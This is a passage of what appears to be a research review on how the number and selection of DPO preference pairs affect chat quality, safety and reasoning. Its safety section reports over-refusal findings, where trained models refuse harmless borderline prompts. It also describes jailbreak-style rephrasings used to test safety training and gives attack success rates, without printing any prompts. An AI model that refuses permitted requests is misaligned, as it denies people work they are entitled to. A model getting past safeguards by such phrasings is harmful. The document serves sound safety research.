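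With far fewer pairs, the model scored below the original. At an average of half a pair per scene, it got worse as it moved away from the reference model. With more pairs, it performed better at the same KL divergence, though moving too far from the reference model still lowered its score. Tian and Goel report using 200,000 training steps in all their experiments, so a smaller set meant more repetition of the same pairs for the same amount of training.

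This helps explain why the results seem to conflict. Adding pairs gives the model more information, which makes a given amount of movement more useful, but in a one-epoch run at a fixed learning rate it also increases the amount of movement. The Olmo 3 sweep changed both together, and beyond 100,000 pairs the extra movement may have hurt some test results more than the new information helped them. The traffic experiment kept the amount of training the same, so the benefit of the information was easier to see. A traffic model this small can't show where a language model's curve would peak, but the experiment shows that a decline with more pairs doesn't necessarily mean the pairs themselves are harmful.

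### What a fair size experiment needs

The subsets should be random and nested. A team can shuffle the full set once, then train on the first 16,250 pairs, the first 32,500 and so on, so that each larger set contains all the smaller ones. Shuffling keeps the mix of topics, the quality gap and the difference in length about the same at every size. Changing the mix can affect scores in surprising ways, as when the Olmo team increased the share of coding prompts in a set of fixed size and scores on coding benchmarks fell.

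Each dataset size also needs several training runs, each with a new shuffle and random seed, because noise alone can create an apparent peak. If five sizes are equally good and their errors are independent, one of the four smaller sizes will have the highest score 80% of the time, and the curve will seem to turn down. With a standard error of 1.8 points, as on AlpacaEval near a 50% win rate, the highest of the five scores will on average be about 2 points above the true value. Retraining at the apparent peak size and on the full set with new seeds would show whether the difference persists.

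Three runs per dataset size may still miss a small decline. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 0.8 points. A drop of less than about 1.6 points would be hard to distinguish from chance, and the limited number of test prompts adds further uncertainty.

The learning rate and β need retuning at every dataset size. Settings should be compared by scoring text the model generates, using different prompts from the final test. If the best value is at the edge of the range tested, the range should be wider. Training with every combination to the end is often unnecessary. In the Qwen3 experiments on the Olmo 3 pairs, the ranking of settings after 30% of training had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking. A team could drop the weakest settings at that stage, though the best setting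 at that point will not always be the best at the end.

Finally, the experiment needs a control with an equal number of updates to separate the effect of new pairs from the effect of longer training. Three runs, all with a batch size of 128 and the same learning-rate settings, would be enough for one comparison.

| Run | Distinct pairs | Epochs | Updates (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small set | 65,000 | 1 | 510 |
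| Small set, repeated | 65,000 | 4 | 2,030 |
| Full set | 260,000 | 1 | 2,030 |

The difference between the two runs on the small set shows the effect of more training on the same pairs. Comparing the repeated small set with the full set shows what the extra 195,000 pairs contribute. If training on the full set produces a worse model than one pass through the small set but a better one than four passes, the new pairs are useful and the run is too long or its learning rate too high. Recording KL divergence and answer length throughout training would help show whether drift or verbosity is the more likely cause.

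Such an experiment is affordable for an 8-billion-parameter model. Mahadik and colleagues used 1,578 GPU-hours for 15 runs at that size on the Olmo 3 pairs, or about 105 per run. At that rate, training once on each of five nested sets from 16,250 to 260,000 pairs would take about 205 GPU-hours, so trying nine settings at each size would take about 1,840. Two more seeds at the best settings would add 410, and three runs on the repeated small set would add 315. The total is about 2,570 GPU-hours, or $7,700 at $3 per GPU-hour, excluding evaluation. Stopping six of the nine settings at 30% of training would cut the tuning cost by almost half.

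## Small selected sets compared with full sets

Several studies report that a few thousand selected pairs train a model as well as tens or hundreds of thousands. This result is hard to interpret unless training on the full set also used suitable settings and a random subset of the same size did clearly worse. Selection also saves little if finding the subset takes a lot of work.

### Reported results

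Deng and colleagues picked 6,000 pairs, about a tenth of UltraFeedback. They favoured pairs with a wide quality gap according to both a separate reward model and the implicit rewards of a small model trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs. They trained two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, one with basic SFT and the other Meta's Instruct model. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates, first with UltraFeedback's original answers and then with answers that the Instruct model wrote to the same prompts.

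| Model and answers | Before DPO | Random 6,000 | Selected 6,000 | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, original answers | 9.6% | 12.3% | 19.5% | 17.3% |
| Instruct model, original answers | 22.9% | 22.7% | 30.0% | 28.6% |
| SFT model, Instruct model's answers | 9.6% | 11.6% | 21.7% | 19.9% |
| Instruct model, its own answers | 22.9% | 31.5% | 36.4% | 32.3% |

The selected pairs beat the full set by 1.4 to 4.1 points. Each setup was run only once, and a test on 805 prompts can barely detect differences of this size, but all four differences favored the selected pairs. With other Instruct models, the advantage was 8.0 points for Mistral 7B, 6.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and only 0.2 for Qwen2.5 14B.

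The same study also varied the size of the subset with β at 0.01 instead of 0.1. On the Instruct model's own answers, 3,000 selected pairs did about as well as the full set of nearly 60,000. The low β also caused the garbled text mentioned earlier. Two Instruct models trained for two epochs on 6,000 selected pairs occasionally produced it, and their win rates fell by more than 10 points. In the Mistral run, the average log-probability of the chosen answers dropped from −400 to −1,400 and that of the rejected answers from −600 to −4,600. βm was therefore about 30, far beyond the margin at which a pair should stop having much influence. Lowering the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁷, or stopping after one epoch, avoided the problem.

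A nearly opposite rule also beat the full set. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, kept the tenth of each dataset with the smallest implicit reward gaps, which are the pairs that an existing DPO model finds hardest to rank correctly. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model on four datasets of 61,000 to 385,000 pairs. The selected tenth beat the full set in seven of eight comparisons, but these came from only four datasets, each with a raw and a length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate. Averaged over the eight comparisons, the selected sets scored 19.0% and the full sets 17.7%, and the largest single difference was 2.7 points.

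Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that the hardest pairs make a model worse because they exceed its capacity. They ranked UltraFeedback's pairs by their loss under DPO models that had not trained on them, then kept the easier half, about 30,000 pairs. Training on this half gave Mistral 7B a length-controlled win rate of 27.1%, compared with 15.1% for DPO on the full set, and gave Llama 3 8B 24.9%, compared with 18.2%. However, the Mistral model did worse at mathematics, scoring 14.5 on GSM8K after training on the easier half and 30.4 after training on the full set. They attribute this partly to the removal of mathematical pairs, many of which rank as difficult, and partly to answers in the wrong format.

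The conflict between these rules is hard to resolve. When Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs with the most negative implicit reward gaps, its win rate against text-davinci-003 was 37%, compared with 83% for 2,000 random pairs. The rule that Qi and colleagues used also includes pairs with negative gaps, yet it did slightly better than random selection on the same dataset. The model they used to select pairs was larger and had much more preference training, so different pairs may have been difficult for it. Chance could also explain part of the conflict, since their selected sets beat random ones by only 0.8 to 2.0 points.

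Selection can also mean combining the best parts of several datasets. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, built UltraMix, a set of 190,000 pairs from five public sources, including the preference data for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. They kept pairs with well-written prompts where a reward model agreed with the label and scored the chosen answer highly, then adjusted the mix of topics. UltraMix is 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 set but gave better results on 13 of 14 benchmarks with a Llama 3.1 model and on all 14 with a Qwen2.5 model. Across eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, average scores were 1.1 to 2.5 points higher with UltraMix.

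UltraMix is much larger than the other selected sets, and its results support adding pairs as well as removing them. An earlier version with 170,000 pairs scored an average of only 0.2 points higher than the Tülu 3 set across the eight models and scored lower on two of them. Djuhera and colleagues then added 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs and 3,000 for information-seeking and reasoning, which raised the average lead to 1.6 points. UltraMix includes pairs that are not in the larger Tülu 3 set, and these may account for some of its advantage.

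The smallest set comes from *Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026). Mistral 7B wrote four answers to each of 13,559 prompts, and three evaluators rated every answer for helpfulness, factuality and conciseness. The dataset includes only the 1,871 answers, out of 54,236, that all three evaluators rated good or all three rated bad. Because these are single answers rather than pairs, the main experiment used KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from answers individually labelled good or bad.

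| Training data for Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.41 | 52.7% |
| DPO, 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs | 7.08 | 54.9% |
| KTO, 20,000 UltraFeedback answers | 7.25 | 54.0% |
| KTO, 1,871 random answers from the new pool | 7.10 | 52.8% |
| KTO, 1,871 selected answers | 7.50 | 57.3% |

The trained models' scores are averages over four seeds, so they are more reliable than most in this field. The filter accepted a similar share of answers from a Llama 3.1 model, but training the model on those answers did not improve its MT-Bench score.

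### Whether the full set had suitable settings

The Qwen3 experiments by Mahadik and colleagues suggest that a selected set can look better simply because the training settings suit a short run. Deng and colleagues used the same learning rate, number of epochs and β (except in the runs with β = 0.01) for every set drawn from UltraFeedback, so the full set received about ten times as many updates as the subset. Qi and colleagues also describe a single training recipe for both the selected and full sets.

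Yao and colleagues used one learning rate for all their methods. DPO on 10,000 pairs and KTO on 20,000 answers both lowered the model's MT-Bench score. Unsuitable settings could explain the drop. So could the source of the answers, because the larger sets contained other models' answers while the selected set contained Mistral's own.

The large gains that Gao, Li and colleagues report on AlpacaEval 2 are also hard to interpret, because they tuned the learning rate for their selected half but took the full-set scores from the paper by Meng and colleagues. Another of their experiments is much fairer to the full set, because they tried five learning rates on all of UltraFeedback and then used the best one for the easier half without retuning. Across four models with three seeds each, including the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4%. A reward model rather than GPT-4 Turbo judged these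 answers, and for one of the four models the best learning rate was the highest one tested.

For the Llama and Qwen models, Djuhera and colleagues used the settings that Lambert and colleagues had chosen for the Tülu 3 data. If these settings favour either set, they should favour the larger Tülu 3 set over UltraMix.

### Random subsets of the same size

A random subset shows how much of the result any small set would achieve and how much comes from careful selection. The table gives the gain on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 from a random tenth of the data, as a share of the gain from the full set. RLHFlow is a mixture of preference data.

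| Study | Training data | Random pairs | Share of the full set's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | UltraFeedback, SFT model | 6,000 | 35% |
| Deng and colleagues | UltraFeedback, Instruct model | 6,000 | None |
| Deng and colleagues | Instruct model's answers, SFT model | 6,000 | 19% |
| Deng and colleagues | Instruct model's answers, Instruct model | 6,000 | 91% |
| Qi and colleagues | SHP | 38,500 | 92% |
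| Qi and colleagues | Skywork | 7,700 | 109% |
| Qi and colleagues | UltraFeedback | 6,100 | 94% |
| Qi and colleagues | RLHFlow | 10,000 | 99% |

In the experiments by Qi and colleagues, a random 10% of the data performed as well as the full set on average. Both averaged 17.7%, and the random subsets beat the full sets in four of the eight comparisons. Choosing the 10% with the paper's selection rule added 1.2 points. The claim that 10% of the data beats the full set is therefore accurate, but it is misleading if it implies that the selection rule was the main reason so little data was enough.

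About 6,000 random pairs from UltraFeedback recovered 94% of the gain in one study and at most 35% in the other, which suggests that training settings matter as much as the data. Deng and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, an eighth of the best rate that Mahadik and colleagues found for Qwen3 models on UltraFeedback. A short run at this rate may end before the model has learned much from ordinary pairs. The selected pairs lowered the training loss fastest, so part of their advantage over random pairs could be that the model learns from them faster. Training on the random 6,000 for more epochs, or at a higher learning rate, would test this.

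Random subsets did better in another experiment by the same team, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and only 2,000 pairs.

| Dataset | Size of full set | Random 2,000 | Selected 2,000 | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 92,858 | 46.5% | 83.3% | 36.8% |
| Helpful and harmless dialogue | 86,372 | 84.3% | 90.3% | 92.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 61,135 | 82.9% | 91.7% | 81.0% |

The random pairs beat the full set on two of the three datasets, although the difference on UltraFeedback was small. The selected pairs did even better, especially on summaries. Simpler selection rules were less reliable. Choosing summary pairs by implicit reward alone gave a win rate of 30.8%, well below random selection, and choosing dialogue pairs by the separate reward model alone gave 82.3%, slightly below random selection.

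### The cost of choosing

All these methods score far more data than they keep. Qi and colleagues took 83 minutes to select a tenth of Skywork and train on it, compared with 126 minutes to train on all of it. If training time is proportional to the number of pairs, training took about 13 of the 83 minutes and selection took the other 70.

The method of Gao, Li and colleagues uses more compute than it saves. It trains six models on half the data each, equivalent to three passes through the full set, before training the final model on the selected pairs. Using 3-billion-parameter models to rank pairs for a 7-billion-parameter one took less compute but gave slightly worse results. For UltraMix, a 70-billion-parameter model rated the prompts from all five sources, and a separate reward model scored both answers. Yao and colleagues ran three evaluators and a critic on every answer, for a total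 of about 217,000 evaluations, or 116 for each answer they kept.

Selecting from existing pairs also saves money only on training, the cheaper part of the budget. At the training cost estimated earlier, one epoch on all of UltraFeedback costs about $55 for an 8-billion-parameter model, so training on a tenth of it saves about $50. Creating 61,135 synthetic pairs would cost roughly $600 to $1,200, and a team would have to pay for all of them before selecting any. A team that picks a random subset doesn't have to label or score the pairs it leaves out. Selection makes more sense when many teams will reuse the chosen set, as they can with UltraMix, or when it improves the final model enough to justify the cost.

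### Choosing pairs before labelling them

Active selection aims to reduce the number of labels needed by choosing which answers to compare before a judge sees them. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in online DPO, where the model writes new answers as it trains. The active method picked the prompts on which the model's answers were least predictable, then the pairs of answers whose implicit rewards differed most. The alternative picked pairs at random from the same kind of pool, with the same number of labels and training steps.

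The experiments covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with four models of up to 7 billion parameters and three seeds per combination. The judges ranged from an old, weak reward model to GPT-5. Each win rate compares the trained model with its own SFT version. The following table shows all the runs judged by a GPT-5 model.

| Task and model | Judge | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
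| Harmlessness, Llama 3.2 3B | GPT-5 mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3 1.7B | GPT-5 mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness, Gemma 2B | GPT-5 mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-5 nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-5 mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |

Random selection won all six comparisons, and 17 of 27 when the other judges are included. It was also faster, taking 9 seconds for one cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model, compared with 181 seconds for active selection.

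In the harmlessness runs with GPT-5 mini, active selection preserved slightly more accuracy on standard benchmarks than random selection did for all three models. It also prevented some severe failures. When the weak reward model was the judge, Gemma's benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 12.4 points with random selection but only 0.4 with active selection, which also had the higher win rate (97% compared with 79%). The random runs varied widely between seeds, which suggests that only some of them collapsed. This protection was unreliable. On general instructions with the same judge, Llama's active runs collapsed, with an average win rate of 44% compared with 81% for random selection.

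A model can collapse in this way and still have a high win rate. In one Gemma run, all 16 sampled answers were empty by step 500, yet the trained model's win rate under a safety reward model was above 70%. The runs with stronger judges are therefore better evidence about selection.

Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs work well in online DPO because the model's own answers already cover what it needs to learn. This fits with Deng and colleagues' finding that a random subset came close to the full set only when the Instruct model trained on its own answers. The active methods of Melikidze and colleagues clearly beat random selection, but they chose among answers from 30 models of very different sizes, and a good selection rule can gain more when the answers differ widely in quality. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method and did not compare small sets with larger ones, so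 their results are strong evidence against that method but weaker evidence against careful selection from an existing dataset.

### Redundancy, wrong labels and over-training

A small set could match or beat the full set because many pairs are redundant, because the full set contains wrong labels, or because the longer training run on the full set over-trains the model. Each of these causes, acting alone, would produce a different pattern of results.

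| Explanation | Random subset of equal size | Full set with corrected labels | Full set with gentler training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Matches the full set | No improvement | No improvement |
| Wrong labels | No better than the full set | Matches the selected set | Little improvement |
| Over-training | Beats the full set | Little improvement | Matches the selected set |

Redundancy explains the results of Qi and colleagues best, since their random 10% subsets matched the full sets on average. Yao and colleagues found something similar when they relaxed their filter. A set of 4,297 answers gave an MT-Bench score of 7.24, and a random 1,871 of those gave 7.20. Redundancy can explain why a small set matches a large one, but not why it would clearly beat it.

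Wrong labels in the full set could explain why a small selected set does better, and they seem to be common. The reward model that Djuhera and colleagues used agreed with only 70% to 80% of the labels in four of their five sources. Some of the disagreements will be mistakes by the reward model or near-ties between answers. But seriously wrong labels do great damage. When Deng and colleagues trained on the 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs whose labels their reward model contradicted most strongly, the win rate was 26%, compared with 83% for random pairs.

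Correcting labels has helped much less than removing pairs. Gao, Li and colleagues report that reversing the UltraFeedback labels that conflicted with a reward model's scores raised the length-controlled win rate by only 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama. They also reversed all the labels on the hardest 40% of a smaller, cleaner dataset of about 7,000 pairs, and performance still dropped when training reached those pairs. This means most of the hard pairs did not have wrong labels, but many still could have, because if 30% were wrong, reversing every label would leave 70% wrong.

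In the summarization experiment by Deng and colleagues, 2,000 random pairs beat the full set of 92,858 by nearly 10 points. With 400 test prompts, the gap is too large to dismiss as sampling error, although it comes from single runs. A random subset has about the same share of wrong labels as the full set, so the most likely reason for the gap is over-training, the over-optimization seen in longer runs. Gao, Li and colleagues found evidence against this explanation in their own experiments. On the smaller dataset, raising or lowering the learning rate neither removed nor delayed the decline that began when training reached the hard pairs.

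Their alternative explanation is that some pairs are too difficult for the model. If so, larger models should benefit from more of the data. They tested this with Qwen2.5 models on the same 7,000 pairs, adding pairs from easiest to hardest. Performance peaked at 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model and 81% for the 14-billion-parameter one. The advantage of the 6,000 pairs that Deng and colleagues selected also nearly disappeared at 14 billion parameters on the length-controlled measure. Dropping pairs may therefore help larger models less, but no model trained in these studies had more than 14 billion parameters.

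## How safety training scales with the number of pairs

Safety training may need fewer preference pairs than chat training, because a model can answer almost any harmful request safely with the same short refusal, while ordinary requests need different replies. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which predates DPO, argued that a model mainly has to recognise harmful prompts to score well on them, and that this should be easier to learn than being helpful. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, add that the number of fundamentally different harmful requests is limited and that refusals use much the same wording.

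A model can easily overapply a rule that is easy to learn. Some early models in the 2022 paper gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) found a similar problem with SFT. A model trained with 2,000 safety examples gave overcautious answers to more than half of the questions in a test of exaggerated safety.

### Gains from the first few thousand pairs

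Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues collected 2,949 harmful requests from nine public datasets and rephrased them in about 20 jailbreak styles, which are ways of wording a request to get past a model's safety training. The resulting dataset, Egida, has 61,830 requests. They gave the training portion to four Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, which the developers had already trained with DPO. Whenever a model gave an unsafe answer, they used it as the rejected answer and a safe answer from another model as the chosen one. Each model therefore had its own set of 2,153 to 6,410 pairs. They tested the models on topics and jailbreak styles that did not appear in training.

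Attack success rates fell by 10 to 30 percentage points. Three of the four models made most of their gains within the first 2,000 pairs, while Qwen-2.5-7B improved roughly linearly. Qwen-2.5-7B may have needed more updates because its learning rate was very low (10⁻⁷), but that can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-8B levelled off early at the same learning rate. The Llama models responded faster in general. After 1,000 pairs, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than Qwen-2.5-72B.

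Another of their experiments supports the idea that harmful requests are alike. They trained models on one to six topics and on one to twelve jailbreak styles. More variety lowered the attack success rate in some cases, but not significantly. The number of pairs mattered more.

OR-Bench measures over-refusal with borderline prompts that look harmful but are safe. On these prompts, three models' refusal rates stayed fairly stable as the training data grew to the full Egida set. Llama-3.1-70B's rate rose sharply after 2,000 pairs and passed 20% near 4,000. It was also the safest of the four models, so some of its safety probably came from refusing more prompts in general. The refusal rates are approximate because refusals were identified by phrases such as "I'm sorry", which can also open a helpful answer.

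Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues then trained two of the models on 10,000 to 100,000 pairs. With 50,000, Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 35% of the borderline prompts and 70% of the hardest ones. Qwen-2.5-72B's refusal rate stayed stable even at 100,000, although its average on a set of general benchmarks fell by about 10%. Llama-3.1-8B kept most of its score on those benchmarks but did much worse on open-ended questions. Those are scored by word overlap with a reference answer, so a change in style could explain part of the drop.

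They conclude that performance starts to decline at 10,000 pairs or more, and that the exact threshold differs between models. The larger sets also included unlabelled data from other sources, so the quality of the pairs may have changed along with their number.

### A vision-language set with a later bend

Safety is harder to learn when the same words can be harmless or harmful. A request for help planning an event is harmless on its own, but it may not be if the user attaches a picture of a riot. A model can also wrongly refuse a harmless request, such as one for an article condemning domestic violence, because the attached picture is disturbing. *ContraSafe-VL* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces 53,101 preference pairs to teach models that process both images and text to tell these cases apart. The dataset includes 10,115 questions that each appear twice, once with an image that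 makes the request safe and once with an image that makes it unsafe.

Nine models answered each question, and reward models scored the answers for harmlessness and helpfulness. The best answer became the chosen answer, and another, picked at random, became the rejected answer. The training loss is DPO's plus a second term, which makes an answer more likely with the image it suits than with the other image. The table shows how results changed with the number of pairs. The safety score is the percentage of answers that a judge model rated harmless, averaged over eight benchmarks.

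| Pairs | Safety score | Over-refusal | Safety gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 87.9 | 4.1% | – |
| 5,000 | 91.4 | 5.0% | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 93.2 | 7.0% | 1.9 |
| 20,000 | 95.9 | 8.9% | 2.6 |
| 30,000 | 96.7 | 8.5% | 1.5 |
| 50,000 | 96.4 | 7.2% | −0.4 |
| 53,101 | 96.9 | 6.3% | – |

The last column divides the gain since the previous row by the number of doublings. For example, going from 1,000 to 5,000 pairs takes 2.3 doublings and adds 3.45 points, or 1.5 per doubling. The gain per doubling increases up to 20,000 pairs, and the curve starts to flatten between 20,000 and 30,000. From 30,000 to the full set, safety improves by only 0.2 points per doubling. Some flattening is inevitable, because only about 4% of answers were still unsafe at 20,000 pairs. The next 10,000 pairs removed about a fifth of those.

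The last two rows give a rough idea of the noise. Adding 6% more pairs raised the safety score by 0.5 points and lowered over-refusal by 1.0, which are larger changes than so little extra data should cause. The dip in safety at 50,000 pairs is therefore probably noise. The reversal in over-refusal is more likely to be real because the changes are larger: it rose by 4.8 points up to 20,000 pairs and then fell by 2.6.

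A model might first learn to refuse anything that looks sensitive, and only later learn which images make a request harmful. The matched images seem to help with the second step. When Wu and colleagues removed them and used ordinary DPO, the model refused more harmless requests at the same high level of safety. Egida has no pairs in which the chosen response is a helpful answer to a harmless request, which may be why over-refusal did not come back down in the Llama models.

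The bend comes at about ten times as many pairs as in Egida, and one likely reason is that SFT had already made the easy gains before DPO began. The full-set score is the one Wu and colleagues report for Qwen2-VL-7B, which scored 71.5 before any of their training and 87.1 after SFT on 20,000 examples from the same dataset. The first 1,000 DPO pairs added only 0.8 points. Those pairs also gave the model little training, since one pass through them at a batch size of 64 would take just 16 updates.

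The content of the pairs matters too. Every Egida pair contrasts a safe answer with an unsafe one that the model itself wrote. In ContraSafe-VL, 46% of the questions are safe, and a randomly picked rejected answer to an unsafe question can still be harmless. Such pairs can be common. In *SPA-VL*, an earlier vision-language dataset by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), a classifier rated only 42% of the rejected answers unsafe, compared with 12% of the chosen ones. The dataset has 93,258 training pairs, and Zhang and colleagues report that models became safer and performed better as its size increased.

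### Pairs with a clear safety difference

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, with the same model trained on a filtered subset of clearer pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe answer. The table gives attack success rates for jailbreak prompts that try to suppress refusals. The rate before training was 34.9%.

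| Pairs | Original data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.6% | 33.9% |
| 500 | 33.3% | 28.8% |
| 1,000 | 31.4% | 24.0% |
| 2,000 | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| 5,000 (5,406 filtered) | 25.0% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 19.8% | – |
| 20,000 | 16.3% | – |
| 40,000 | 12.2% | – |
| 63,094 | 9.9% | – |

A model trained on 1,000 filtered pairs was about as safe as one trained on 5,000 original pairs, and 2,000 filtered pairs did about as well as 40,000 original ones. Each doubling of the original data, from 1,000 pairs to the full set, lowered the attack success rate by an average of 3.6 points, with no clear bend in the curve.

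The full set gave a much worse result than the filtered pairs alone, even though it includes them. The remaining pairs must therefore have harmed training. For example, if both answers in a pair are unsafe, DPO makes one of them more likely.

The flat start of both curves is weak evidence of how much the first few hundred pairs help, because the smallest runs made so few updates. Each run lasted two epochs at a batch size of 256, so 100 pairs gave about one update and 1,000 gave about eight.

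The model trained on 5,406 filtered pairs had a very low attack success rate, but it also refused 69% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 48% before training. Guan and colleagues do not report over-refusal for the smaller sets, so more frequent refusal in general may explain part of the fall in attack success. The same filtered pairs worked much better on a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B. Its attack success rate on these jailbreaks fell from 30% to zero, and its over-refusal rate fell from 10.8% to 8.8%. When trained on all 63,094 original pairs instead, it had an attack success rate of 12.5% and an over-refusal rate of 9.2%.

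Later training can undo much of the gain. When Guan and colleagues followed DPO with SFT on 20,000 ordinary instruction examples, the average success rate of role-play jailbreaks across three models rose from 2.7% to 43.6%, and average over-refusal fell from 27.7% to 17.5%. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that safety persisted through later DPO for helpfulness, but in the different setting of models that carry out tasks. It also found a consistent negative correlation between safety and helpfulness across its training runs, even though some of the models that supplied its data were both safe and helpful.

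### Safety compared with factual knowledge

The persuasion experiment described earlier tests more directly whether safety needs fewer pairs, because the same training runs covered both safety and factual questions. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* introduced a test called DuET-PD, in which someone argues against a model's multiple-choice answer for three turns. The next table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave up a correct answer under misleading arguments and corrected a wrong one under valid arguments. The training data rewarded only resistance and correct initial answers.

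| Pairs | Gave up correct answer: safety | Gave up correct answer: factual | Accepted correction: safety | Accepted correction: factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 97% | 72% | 99% |
| 5,404 | 14% | 72% | 65% | 92% |
| 10,764 | 2% | 24% | 10% | 50% |
| 16,124 | 1% | 12% | 4% | 28% |
| 25,610 | 1% | 7% | 1% | 14% |

Resistance developed much faster on safety questions than on factual ones. With 5,404 pairs, the model gave up 14% of its correct safety answers but 72% of its correct factual ones. These pairs came from 236 questions, so the model did not need many different examples. This is good evidence that safety can saturate with fewer pairs than factual knowledge, although choosing a safe option from a list is easier than writing a safe answer.

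The drawback also grew faster for safety. Going from 5,404 to 10,764 pairs reduced the rate of giving up correct safety answers by 12 percentage points, but acceptance of valid corrections fell by 54 percentage points.

Adding pairs that rewarded accepting valid corrections largely kept the model from rejecting nearly every correction as the training data grew. With 48,332 pairs of both kinds, the model accepted 70% of corrections on safety questions and gave up 14% of its correct answers. It resisted less well than the model trained only on resistance.

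A model also needs knowledge to recognise some harmful requests. Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrate RLHF*, give the example of the word "acetomorphine", which means heroin but looks much like "acetaminophen", a common painkiller. They added increasing amounts of safety data to about 260,000 general examples and trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct on each mixture. On prompts with malicious intent but no explicitly harmful content, safety improved quickly and then levelled off. On prompts with explicitly harmful content, where the model may need to know what a term refers to, safety was still improving at the largest amount tested. General ability tended to decline as the safety data grew.

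### Perfect training metrics without a change in behaviour

DPO can also fail to make a model safer. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) describe three failed attempts on a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. In one, they paired good refusals with harmful answers that the model itself had written. After 153 updates on this small dataset, the model ranked almost all the training pairs correctly, and the average gap between the implicit rewards was 1.03. It still refused none of 16 new harmful requests. In a separate check on four of the training prompts, it complied with all of them.

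Implicit rewards measure change from the reference model, so they can be high even if the chosen answer remains very unlikely. The average implicit reward of the refusals was 0.85. With β at 0.1, their log-probability rose by 8.5 on average, which corresponds to becoming about 4,900 times more likely. A refusal that started with a probability of one in a billion would then have a probability of about one in 200,000, so the model would still almost never write it.

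Testing only 16 requests leaves some uncertainty, since a model that refuses 15% of requests could refuse none of the 16 by chance. But a later attempt to make the next version of the model safe used about 28,400 pairs from other sources and also failed, so the shortage of pairs was probably not the main problem.

Before its safety training, this next version refused only 1% to 3% of harmful requests. The models in the Egida experiments, by contrast, had already been through extensive preference training, so DPO could strengthen an existing tendency to refuse. Menezes and colleagues eventually got the model to refuse harmful requests by using SFT on 1,539 refusals mixed with helpful answers. The final model refused 97.2% of 218 new harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones.

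### What goes into the pairs

The source of the refusals also affects over-refusal. Li and colleagues compared human-written refusals with refusals that Index-1.9B-Chat wrote when instructed to, using each as the chosen answers for training that model. The SFT model assigned low probability to the human-written refusals, and training on them made it refuse too often and lose other skills. Training on its own refusals taught it to decline unsafe requests without these side effects. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) recommends a similar approach, in which the chosen answer is safe, helpful and natural for the model. This approach drops any prompt for which none of the model's sampled answers is safe, so a model that almost always complies with unsafe requests would provide few pairs.

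When Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues mixed ordinary preference pairs with safety pairs, every mixture gave a higher attack success rate than safety pairs alone, and they advise against mixing. They did not report how the mixtures affected over-refusal, which adding ordinary pairs might reduce. Menezes and colleagues measured both over-refusal and refusal of harmful requests in SFT experiments that kept the refusals fixed and raised the share of general examples from 10% to 50%. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% to 5.9% (from 11 to 2 of 34 harmless prompts), and refusal of harmful requests fell from 100% to 87.5% (from 16 to 14 of 16 prompts).

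The mix of harmful requests may matter as well. Tan and colleagues chose 14,000 safety examples, 10,000 of them with explicitly harmful content, and used a version of DPO that leaves out less important parts of each answer. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained this way gave safe answers to 90.2% of real harmful queries from a search app, compared with 77.5% after ordinary DPO with 60,000 safety examples, and it also scored higher on general benchmarks. Because both the data and the training method changed, the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the choice of examples. *DOG-DPO* (2026) changed only the selection, and 11.6% of the safety pairs gave results competitive with the full set on six safety benchmarks.

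## How reasoning performance scales with the number of pairs

The number of pairs at which reasoning stops improving varies between experiments. In the Olmo 3 sweep, scores on competition problems were still rising at 100,000 pairs, while in two other studies gains in mathematics had almost stopped by 5,000. Reasoning might need more pairs than safety, and perhaps more than chat, because each mathematics problem needs its own solution and one wrong step can spoil it. A refusal can be much the same for every harmful request.

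### How reasoning pairs are made

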